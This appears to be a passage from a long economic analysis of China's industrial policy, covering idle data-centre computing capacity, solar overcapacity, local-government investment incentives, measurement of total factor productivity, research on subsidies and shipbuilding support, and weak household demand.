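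The first figure comes from the industry ministry, as reported in IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The others come from 虎嗅网's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). The ministry's figure is weak evidence of how much useful work the chips do, because a rack can be full of chips that nobody has switched on.

The 30% figure reflects both slow running and idle time, so it does not mean that 70% of the chips stand idle. Zhang Jin, of Tencent's cloud business, explained it as rated computing power multiplied by 0.6 for how fast the chips run and by 0.5 for how fully they are loaded. At the same speed, a centre with a full load all year would score only 60%. Idle time still wastes half of the possible work, and slow running accounts for the rest of the gap.

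Some companies, meanwhile, can't get enough computing capacity. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no chips in its cloud servers were idle, according to 虎嗅网. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 data-centre sites and found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute this to the industry's history of building for many small customers. Small amounts of capacity scattered across many counties are of little use to a developer training a large model.

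In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, described two further mismatches. Computing is scarce at peak hours and idle at other times, and places with cheap electricity tend to lack customers. A county that measures success by money invested and racks installed has little reason to consider such mismatches before it builds.

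### Xi's question and foreign complaints

At a national conference on cities in July 2025, Xi himself complained that whenever officials proposed projects, they named the same few things, artificial intelligence, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked whether every province had to develop in those directions. He also said officials should look at a place's debt as well as its growth and major projects. 119 of the city plans for 2026 to 2030, which came later, still named AI.

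The extra output also concerns other governments, because some of it is exported. China exported 2.355 million new-energy vehicles in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier and nearly a third of its production. The consultancy AlixPartners forecast that China's car exports would rise by 41% in 2026 while demand at home fell by 27.7% (Ren, 2026, *Will slowing car sales in China reignite brutal price war*). In 2024, the United States put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, and the European Union added duties of up to 35.3% after an investigation found unfair subsidies.

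China rejects the charge of overcapacity. In May 2024, Xi told the French president and the head of the European Commission that China had no such problem, whether judged by comparative advantage or by global demand. The argument is partly right. A country can export much of what it makes without having too many factories, as Germany has done with cars for decades. Chinese electric cars are also cheap partly because their makers are good at building them, and cheap solar panels help every country that wants to cut emissions.

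But the argument doesn't fit solar manufacturing in 2026. Liu's 50% figure covers panels for export as well as for China, and China makes most of the world's panels, so its factories have more capacity than the whole world is using. In this industry, the "involution" that Chinese leaders criticise at home and the "overcapacity" they deny abroad refer to much the same factories.

### Earlier campaigns

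China has closed excess capacity before. In 2016 the government set out to remove 100 to 150 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity within five years, and it reached the top of that range in 2018. Provinces received closure targets, and the central government created a fund of 100 billion yuan to help laid-off steel and coal workers. Prices and profits recovered.

Solar factories are harder to close by decree than steel mills. Many steel mills were old, dirty or illegal, so officials could justify choosing them for closure. Most solar plants are new and privately owned, and the plant with the best machines may be the least profitable because it also has the largest loans.

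The present campaign began in July 2024, when the Politburo called for an end to "involution-style" competition. A year later a Party commission chaired by Xi demanded the orderly exit of outdated capacity and action against disorderly price-cutting. Since then regulators have tightened energy limits for solar producers and introduced common rules for calculating costs to help them prove that a company is selling below cost. In April 2026 the government stopped refunding value-added tax on solar exports.

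The companies have tried too. In August, eight polysilicon producers publicly promised not to sell below cost (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). On 11 October, two days after the guidelines came out, eight producers met privately to discuss cutting output and ending below-cost sales, according to *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026). Liu, who runs one of the companies that would gain from higher prices, said in November that the results so far were not significant and that no industry yet had an ideal answer. He still thought polysilicon had the best chance, because five or six companies own over 80% of capacity.

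These meetings are hard to reconcile with measure 15 of the guidelines, which calls for stronger enforcement against monopolies and unfair competition. Selling below cost to destroy a rival can be unfair competition, but an agreement between rivals on prices and output is normally a cartel. The guidelines don't explain how a regulator should stop below-cost selling without tolerating cartels. Measure 15 is more useful against the local governments that cause the problem. China's anti-monopoly law also forbids officials to shut out competitors from other provinces, and better rules on market entry would make it harder for a city to reserve its taxi or bus orders for the local carmaker.

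### Can the warning bind?

The State Council had already limited local support for companies. Since August 2024, its regulations have barred local governments from giving particular companies tax breaks or subsidies without a proper legal basis. In January 2025, it told local governments not to set up investment funds to attract companies, and encouraged existing funds to lower or drop their local investment quotas.

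A determined city can get round such rules. If it can't give a robot company a subsidy, it can invest in a training centre that buys the company's robots. It can also offer cheap land, a new road or lenient terms from a state-owned landlord. The guidelines add to the difficulty because measure 16 calls for government funds to do more to draw in private money. The funds are supposed to steer investors towards favoured technologies without concentrating them all in the same ones.

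The government has punished officials for bad investments, though usually when they had also done something easier to prove. In 2004 it halted a huge steelworks that a private company, Tieben, was building in Changzhou. Officials had split the project into 22 parts to avoid central approval, and eight people in government and banking were punished. In early 2017 vice-governors of Jiangsu and Hebei received formal demerits after steelmakers in their provinces made substandard steel or built capacity without permission. Li Zaiyong, a former Party chief of Liupanshui in Guizhou, borrowed heavily for tourist projects that mostly ended up idle. In 2024 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for taking bribes as well as abusing his power.

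Bad judgement is harder to punish. Investigators would have to show that an investment was blind when the official made it, not just that it failed later. By the time it fails, the official may have changed posts twice, and a successor will have signed some of the papers. A city can also postpone a major loss by lending its factory more money.

The threat could also lead to more copying. An official who fears blame for a failed investment may refuse to back an unusual company and instead follow neighbouring cities, because investigators are unlikely to punish a city for choosing AI when 119 cities have done so.

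Controls applied before money is spent look more promising. According to 虎嗅网, the NDRC has tightened approval of large new data centres. AsiaOne reports that regulators have quietly held back some stock-market listings of humanoid-robot companies since the debut of Unitree, the best-known of them. Unitree's shares rose more than fivefold on the first day, then fell 55% from their peak. One person described the listings as frozen, and another said they had only slowed. Either way, companies can't easily get around the restriction, because they need permission to list. But informal guidance has no published criteria, so a company with real customers may also have to wait, and regulators can drop the guidance without announcing it.

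### Should the state stop choosing projects?

Asked about the roles of government and the market, the NDRC official said the government should improve the business environment, correct market failures and keep competition orderly, but should still plan ahead and guide industry.

Some economists would go further. China Daily's *Guidelines address gap between 'old' and 'new' sectors* (2026) combines excerpts from interviews with Zhong Huiyong, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Teng Tai, who directs a private research institute. According to the excerpts, governments should pay for basic research, protect intellectual property and police competition, but should not select projects or allocate resources in place of the market. Companies would choose the technology and customers would judge it. The head of the electronics company TCL made a narrower request in March 2026, urging state investors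 to stay out of competitive industries, according to Caixin Global.

Supporters of intervention can point to Nio and to solar power. The Chinese solar companies that survived an earlier bust, in 2013, went on to supply most of the world with panels at prices few had thought possible. Private investors might never have built so much so early. During that bust, the main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech, then one of the world's largest panel makers, went bankrupt, and many people concluded that China had wasted its money. The industry's later success doesn't help the banks that lent to Suntech, but a national government can reasonably care more about the industry than about one set of lenders.

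The same China Daily excerpts make a similar case for computing, arguing that fears of a surplus "need not be overstated". Nearly every industry can use computing power, and a company in Shanghai can rent it from Inner Mongolia, so an empty data centre in one county doesn't prove that China has too many. Xie Rendong, a manager at Tencent's cloud business, said demand was growing three times faster than supply, though his company sells computing power.

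How well this works depends on how long the idle assets stay useful. American telecoms companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, but fibre lasts for decades, and much of it carried internet traffic years after its owners had gone bankrupt. A data centre's building and power supply also last, but its chips, which account for much of the cost, may be out of date within a few years. A county takes a modest risk if it puts up a building and waits for a customer before buying chips. If it buys them straight away to meet a target for installed computing power, it will own mostly old equipment by the time customers arrive.

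## Does this approach raise productivity?

The October guidelines make a large rise in total factor productivity (TFP) the hallmark of new quality productive forces. It is too early to know whether the guidelines will produce such a rise, since the main international estimates for China stop in 2023, the year Xi began using the phrase. But China has subsidised favoured industries and research for decades, and economists have measured some of the results.

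### Calculating TFP growth

Nobody can observe TFP directly, so economists calculate its growth from the growth of output, capital and labour:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. Suppose output grows by 5%, capital grows by 6%, labour shrinks by 0.5%, and each share is one half. Capital contributes 3 percentage points and labour subtracts 0.25, so TFP grows by 5 − 3 + 0.25 = 2.25%. If capital grows by 8% and nothing else changes, TFP grows by only 1.25%, because the country has paid for more machines and buildings without getting any more output.

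The result also depends on the shares of capital and labour, which economists have to estimate. Liao's newsletter article *Beyond Demographics* puts China's growth in 2013–2023 at 6.05% a year, capital growth at 8.32% and capital's share at 43%. Capital then contributes about 3.6 percentage points of growth, which leaves 2.5 for labour and TFP together. If capital's share were 50%, it would contribute 4.2 points and leave 1.9.

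Labour productivity, or output per worker, is easier to calculate than TFP, but it also rises when each worker has more capital. In the first example it rises by about 5.5%, and 3.25 points of that come from the extra capital. 国家统计局, the national statistics bureau, reports that labour productivity rose 6.1% in 2025, which is consistent with either fast or slow TFP growth.

### Idle plants, doubtful data and falling prices

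Idle plants still count as capital, so they lower measured TFP. The example with 8% capital growth could describe a country whose extra plants all stand idle. If demand picks up three years later and the plants start running, measured TFP will jump, although the technology hasn't changed. Over a few years, then, measured TFP growth depends on demand as well as innovation.

Errors in GDP matter even more. If official growth is one percentage point too high and the input figures are right, TFP growth is also one percentage point too high. Xia (2026) notes in *A shift-share analysis of productivity growth* that local officials have a political reason to report that they met their targets. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that China's economy shrank in 2022, when official figures showed growth of about 3%.

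Errors in measuring prices are a less obvious problem. Suppose a solar company sells 10% more panels at prices 30% lower. Its revenue falls by 23%, and statisticians need an accurate price index to see that its output rose. If their index shows prices falling by only 20%, they will conclude that output fell by about 4%. An index that exaggerates the price fall makes output look too high.

This matters for the whole economy because Chinese prices have been falling. In 2025 GDP grew by 4.0% in current prices and by 5.0% after adjusting for price changes, so the statisticians estimated that prices fell by about 1%. If prices actually fell by half that, GDP growth and TFP growth were both half a point lower than the official figures imply.

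### How fast has China's TFP grown?

Brandt et al. (2024) found that China's total factor productivity growth slowed from 3.1% a year in 2000–09 to 1.1% in 2010–19. They also found that China used its capital less efficiently after a surge of spending on infrastructure and housing in response to the 2008 financial crisis.

The best-known international estimates of total factor productivity (TFP) are in the Penn World Table, a database for comparing countries' incomes and productivity. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy* reports that the table's last two main editions differ sharply on China. The tenth showed China's TFP shrinking between 2009 and 2019, which put the country 83rd out of 118. The eleventh, released in October 2025, shows it growing by 2.3% a year over the same period and puts China sixth.

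| Source | Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt et al. | 2000–09 | 3.1% |
| Brandt et al. | 2010–19 | 1.1% |
| Penn World Table 10 | 2009–19 | Below zero |
| Penn World Table 11 | 2009–19 | 2.3% |
| Xinhua | 2013–23 | 2.2% |

The estimates of China's capital and labour barely changed between the two editions, but the compilers switched to official GDP figures, as University of Groningen's *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* confirms. Earlier editions used a series by Harry Wu, an economist at Peking University who thinks the official figures are too high. In MNI's *China's Growth To Slow Without Model Changes*, Wu put GDP growth at 6.9% a year between 2000 and 2023, against the official 8.3%. With the same capital and labour, using Wu's figure instead of the official one would lower annual TFP growth by 1.4 percentage points.

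Wu estimates industrial growth from the physical output of more than a hundred commodities, such as tonnes of coal and metres of cloth. For services such as education, finance and health care, Wu assumes that output per worker doesn't grow, while the official figures imply growth of 5% to 6%. If those services made up a fifth of the economy, that assumption alone would lower the estimate of GDP growth by about 1.1 percentage points.

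Robert Inklaar, one of the database's compilers, told The Economist that physical measures fit Chinese industry less well as its products become more sophisticated. A tonne of steel made in 2023 may be much better than one made in 2000. Inklaar also counted at least seven economies where output per worker in such services had grown by more than 2% a year. These are good reasons to think Wu's figures are too low. Inklaar's other points are that researchers find the official numbers easier to trace and that other emerging economies also have doubtful data, but neither makes the official figures accurate.

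TFP growth of 1% to 2% a year since 2010 seems the most reasonable estimate, though even that range is uncertain. There is more agreement that growth slowed after the 2000s. Brandt et al. estimate a slowdown, and Xia notes that the new Penn figures also show one, though it is gentler.

The choice of figures has affected how Chinese media describe the country's record. In October 2025 China Daily used the older edition to report that China's TFP growth had fallen below the American rate in 2012. Four months later Xinhua reported, without naming the study, that China ranked third among 120 economies for 2013–2023. The period and rank match the new Penn edition.

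Xu Zhaoyuan, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told Xinhua that China needs TFP growth of about 2% a year to reach its 2035 development goals. The new Penn figures imply that China only has to maintain its recent pace, which would hardly count as the "large rise" in the guidelines. If the 1.1% estimate is more accurate, China has to nearly double its TFP growth.

### Where productivity has slowed

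Xia used China's economic censuses of 2013, 2018 and 2023 to divide labour productivity growth among 18 sectors. Total growth was 44.5% over the first five years and 43.8% over the second. The second figure is hard to reconcile with official data, which show real GDP growing by about 5% a year and employment falling slightly. That implies output per worker rose by roughly 31%, compared with about 40% in the first period. The apparent stability of Xia's totals is therefore doubtful, though the pattern across sectors may still be informative.

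Manufacturing's contribution fell from 17.4 points to 8.5. Productivity growth slowed in 21 of 31 manufacturing branches, including steel, cement, textiles and food processing. Services such as software, retail and business services made up much of the difference. China's electric cars, batteries and solar panels evidently didn't prevent a broad slowdown in manufacturing, which supports the guidelines' attention to traditional industries.

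Workers moving to more productive sectors added only 2.3 points in the first period and 1.7 in the second. With only 18 sectors, Xia can't detect moves within a sector, such as from a bad battery maker to a good one. Those moves may have more room to raise productivity, so the small gains from moves between sectors may be less discouraging for Xi's "innovative allocation of production factors" than they seem.

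### The cost of industrial policy

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that China spends about 4% of GDP a year on favoured sectors through cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. The estimate is based on listed companies' financial reports and the land registry. At that rate, the spending would have been 5.6 trillion yuan in 2025, more than the 3.93 trillion the whole country spent on research and development.

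Much of this money is transferred from taxpayers to companies rather than lost to the economy. The loss arises because the money changes which companies get capital and labour. Suppose an ordinary factory buys machines as long as each new one adds at least 10 yuan of output a year. A city pays a favoured factory 4 yuan a year per machine, so that factory keeps buying until the last machine adds only 6 yuan. Moving that machine to the ordinary factory would raise total output by 4 yuan a year without using more capital.

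Garcia-Macia and colleagues used a model of many companies to estimate that subsidies, trade barriers and regulations together lowered China's total factor productivity (TFP) by about 1.2%. Subsidies tended to cause too much production, while trade barriers and regulations caused too little.

That 1.2% is a reduction in the level of TFP, and it doesn't recur each year. It equals roughly half a year's growth on the new Penn figures, so ending industrial policy would give China a useful gain but wouldn't by itself restore the growth of the 2000s. The estimate covers only misallocation, so if a subsidy helped a battery maker learn to cut its costs, that benefit wouldn't be counted.

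According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, the IMF estimates that misallocated investment reduces GDP by 2%. The IMF recommends halving unwarranted support and making it easier for failing companies to go bankrupt.

### Subsidies to listed companies

Since 2007, companies listed on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the cash subsidies they receive. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) used these disclosures in *Picking Winners?* to follow subsidies through 2018. The annual total grew from $4 billion to $29 billion over that period. They used a language model to sort the subsidies by purpose, and research assistants checked the results.

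They then estimated each company's total factor productivity (TFP) by comparing its sales with its workers, assets and purchased inputs, industry by industry. This let them ask whether productive companies got more money and whether the money made companies more productive.

China's subsidies don't seem to have gone to more productive companies or made companies more productive. Larger and more profitable companies received more, but among companies of similar size and profit, the less productive ones tended to receive more. Companies' total factor productivity fell slightly after they received subsidies. Even subsidies for research or better equipment had no clear effect on productivity, and research subsidies didn't noticeably increase research spending.

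Employment rose in the year a company received a subsidy, then tended to fall back the next year. Branstetter and colleagues suspect that some companies hired people temporarily to qualify. In interviews, consultants and managers described brokers who find subsidies, fill in the forms and take a share of the money. A company that uses a broker may not change its plans, or even know what the subsidy was for.

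These findings should worry Chinese officials, but the study doesn't prove that subsidies caused the decline. A city government may give money to a company because it expects the company to struggle. The data also leave out tax breaks, cheap loans and unlisted companies. The largest category of subsidy was "unknown", because many companies gave no useful description.

Sales are also an imperfect measure of output. Branstetter and colleagues adjusted for average prices in each industry but not for each company's own prices. If a subsidised company cut its prices more than its rivals did, it would look less productive even if it made more goods with the same workers. This bias could be large in industries with the most intense price wars.

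### The shipbuilding campaign

China made less than a tenth of the world's ships around 2000 and became the largest producer within a decade. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, studied what government support contributed to this growth. Most of the subsidies were secret, so the researchers inferred them from changes in shipyards' costs after the main policies began in 2006. They then simulated the world shipbuilding industry with and without each kind of support.

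They put the total at 624 billion yuan, in the prices of 2000.

| Support | Billion yuan | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 431 | Cheap land for new shipyards |
| Production | 156 | Cheap steel, finance for buyers |
| Investment | 37 | Low-interest long-term loans, tax relief on equipment |

Between 2006 and 2013, China's shipbuilding policy raised investment in the industry by 140% and the entry of new companies by 120%. It increased China's share of the world market by more than 40%, mostly by taking share from Japan and South Korea. But for every 100 yuan of subsidy, Chinese shipbuilders gained only 18 yuan of profit over their lifetimes. The money attracted many inefficient yards, and a lot of them had no work when orders collapsed after 2008.

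Entry subsidies did worst because they mainly attracted small, inefficient companies. Support for production and investment favoured larger shipyards with lower costs, and raised the industry's revenue by 153 yuan for every 100 yuan spent. Revenue can overstate the benefit, though, because a yard can sell more ships and still lose money on them.

Support during slumps would have been nearly twice as effective at raising long-term profit as support during booms, when expansion costs more and weak companies can survive. China mostly provided support during booms. After the crash, the government stopped new entry and drew up a "White List" of yards that would get priority. Returns improved considerably, even though the list favoured state-owned yards over some more efficient ones.

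The best argument for the policy is that more ships made shipping cheaper. Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that freight rates fell by 6% and China's annual trade rose by $144 billion, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. Only part of the extra trade is a gain, because exporters still had to make the goods and foreign customers shared the benefit of lower rates. Still, the policy achieved more than shipbuilders' profits show. The study found little evidence, however, that yards learned from one another or that other Chinese industries gained much know-how.

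The lesson from shipbuilding for robots or AI is mainly about which kind of support to offer. Cities find it easiest to offer cheap land for new factories, and that wasted the most money in shipbuilding.

### Studies that found gains

*Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, covered China's medium and large industrial companies from 1998 to 2007. It found that support raised productivity growth when it went to competitive sectors or when governments spread it widely enough to encourage competition. A company that receives an entire subsidy may have less reason to improve than one that shares the same money with rivals.

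Tax incentives for research have a mixed record but seem to raise productivity. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen and three colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that gives companies a lower tax rate once their research spending passes a threshold. About 24% of reported research spending was other costs relabelled as research, but the paper estimates that doubling real research spending would raise a company's productivity by 9%. This supports the larger tax deduction in measure 4, as long as inspectors can limit relabelling.

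Results can also depend on which companies researchers compare. Branstetter and colleagues describe a disagreement over Innofund, a national grant programme for small technology companies. Guo, Guo and Jiang compared recipients with similar companies that got no grant, and found that recipients became more productive. Wang, Li and Furman used the programme's own scores to compare companies just above and just below the cut-off, and found no gain in survival, patents or venture funding.

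Wang and colleagues' method isolates the effect of the grant better, because companies on either side of a cut-off should be almost alike. With the other method, a capable manager may be the reason a company both won a grant and later did well. But the two teams measured different outcomes, so both could be right.

*Picking 'winners' in China* (Howell, 2017) found that subsidies increased innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced companies' economic performance. A company can develop a new product and lose money on it, or file patents it never uses, so patents alone can't show that total factor productivity has risen.

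More recently, Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu used language models to analyse about three million government documents from 2000 to 2022. According to SCCEI's summary, *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, industrial policy worked best when cities fitted it to local strengths. In cities that copied others, companies had lower revenue, profits and productivity. These cities were also less likely to use more advanced tools such as research support.

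This supports the guidelines' principle that each place should work from its own conditions. But bad city management may explain part of the result, since a badly run city is more likely both to copy and to have weak companies.

### Does AI raise productivity?

Xia thinks a well-designed AI programme could revive productivity growth in mature industries. The evidence from Chinese companies is encouraging but weak. In a 2024 article in the Chinese journal *Management World*, Yao Jiaquan and colleagues measured listed companies' use of AI from the language of their annual reports and patents. Companies that used more AI by this measure had higher total factor productivity (TFP), which Yao and colleagues attributed partly to changes in workforce skills.

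However, a company can write about AI without using it much, and well-managed companies may adopt AI early because they are already productive. A more convincing study would compare similar factories before and after they installed the same system, and include the cost of the software, the engineers and any lost production. Chinese officials could arrange this fairly easily, because AI Plus already has hundreds of selected sites.

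The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, reports very large benefits from digital technology in general. In *中国数字经济发展研究报告*, it says that each 1% increase in digital investment lowers companies' ratio of operating costs to revenue by 9.17%. If so, a company that spends 80 yuan to earn 100 could cut its costs to about 73 by raising its digital budget by 1%, and almost any company would do that at once. The figure probably reflects differences between companies that digital investment only partly explains, and it concerns costs and profits rather than TFP.

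### Scoring the new forces

Many Chinese scholars use composite indexes instead of TFP. Wang Jue and Wang Rongji's *新质生产力：指标构建与时空演进* (2024) is an influential example. It scores provinces on workers, materials and tools, combining indicators such as years of schooling, wages, robots, forest cover, optical cable, research spending and patents per person into one number.

Most of these indicators measure conditions that might help productivity. If a province installs more robots and cable but produces no more than before, its index score rises even though its TFP, the guidelines' own hallmark of success, falls.

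Wages reflect results, but they also reflect how rich a province already is, so Shanghai will score well whether or not it has improved lately. An increase in forest cover doesn't show whether factories have become more efficient, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

Such an index could still be useful if provinces with high scores went on to have faster TFP growth. To test this, researchers would have to choose the indicators in advance and check TFP growth several years later. Until someone does that, the scores are better read as inventories of what provinces have.

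The National Bureau of Statistics publishes a composite index of new growth drivers, though it doesn't present it as an index of new quality productive forces. The bureau's *China's New Economic Growth Drivers Index Increased by 12.5% in 2025* reports that the innovation component rose by 12.9% and the "network economy" component by 10.8%. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, reported that the overall index had reached 153, from a base of 100 in 2022. Total factor productivity would have risen by only about 7% over those three years, even at the 2.2% annual rate that Xinhua reported for the previous decade. Both figures could be accurate, since new activities can grow very fast without making the whole economy much more efficient.

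*Decomposition of Total Factor Productivity and Industry Spillover Effects*, a conference paper, uses the stricter measure, total factor productivity (TFP), as the core indicator of the new forces. It describes slower TFP growth as the main cause of China's recent slowdown.

Local officials need a measure they can calculate every year. Xinhua reports that Quanjiao, a county in Anhui, rates factories by tax and revenue per *mu* of land (about 667 square metres) and gives the best ones larger subsidies. This at least rewards results, but a factory can score well by packing expensive machines onto a small site or by assembling costly parts that other companies made.

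### Is weak demand the real limit?

Many economists think the guidelines concentrate on the wrong problem. Chinese companies can already make more than they can sell, while household consumption is about two-fifths of GDP, well below the share in most large economies. If a factory has customers for 70% of what it can make, a better machine may just add to its idle capacity.

The IMF (2026) described private demand in China as lacklustre, with inflation averaging zero in 2025. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2026) traced this to the property slump and the strain it put on local governments. Households save more because their flats have lost value, and cities have cut spending as land revenue has fallen. The Standard's *IMF urges China to speed up structural reform raises growth forecasts* reported that the IMF called a move to consumption-led growth China's main policy priority. The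 IMF wanted more forceful stimulus, measures to reduce household saving and less support for industry.

Exports have covered part of the shortfall. The National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局) attributed 2.6 percentage points of the 5.0% growth in 2025 to consumption, including government consumption, 0.8 to investment and 1.6 to net exports. Almost a third of growth therefore came from a rising trade surplus, which other governments may not accept indefinitely.

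The October guidelines contain little about household spending. Measure 11 calls for incentives to buy green products, and measure 5 presents China's huge market mainly as a place to use new technology. Nothing in the guidelines covers pensions, health insurance or household incomes, which affect how much people feel they need to save.

Officials answer that other policies deal with demand. The Party's October 2025 proposals for the five-year plan call for a marked rise in household consumption's share of the economy. NDRC's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) attributes more than 2.6 trillion yuan of sales to 300 billion yuan of subsidies for people who replaced cars, appliances and other goods. It also lists cheaper housing loans and childcare subsidies.

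The 2.6 trillion yuan includes purchases that people would have made anyway, and some households only replaced a fridge a year early. The subsidies are also small compared with the support for industry. If the IMF working paper's estimate of 4% of GDP is right and the government cut that support by half, it would save about 2.8 trillion yuan a year, more than nine times the trade-in budget. Much of the saving would come from tax breaks and cheap land, so the government couldn't hand all of it to households as cash.

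Some academics reply that China needs higher productivity whatever happens to demand. Liu Qiao, a Peking University economist, argued in China Daily's *Total factor productivity critical for future growth* (2026) that research spending helps raise total factor productivity. The economists quoted in China Daily on the guidelines took a middle position. They wanted companies to spread technology through traditional industries and policy to expand "effective demand", so that innovation leads to wider productivity gains.

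In the long run, higher productivity can make higher consumption possible. A factory that gets more from each hour of work can raise wages or cut prices, and either lets people buy more. But its owners may keep the gain as profit, or workers may save the extra wages because they worry about medical bills. A price cut may mostly benefit foreign customers.

The timing suggests that weak demand isn't the whole explanation for China's productivity problem. Brandt et al. found slower TFP growth throughout the 2010s, and Wu told MNI that efficiency began to fall markedly in 2012–2014, years before the housing slump started in 2021. During the 2010s, heavy spending on property and infrastructure kept demand up but lowered the return on capital, so this kind of stimulus can make TFP worse.

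Since 2021, weak demand has probably become a larger part of the problem. It leaves new factories short of customers, which directly lowers measured TFP, and it discourages companies from buying better equipment. Supporting household incomes would help existing plants use more of their capacity without adding new plants. It would also give more factories a reason to buy better machine tools, though it wouldn't itself create them.
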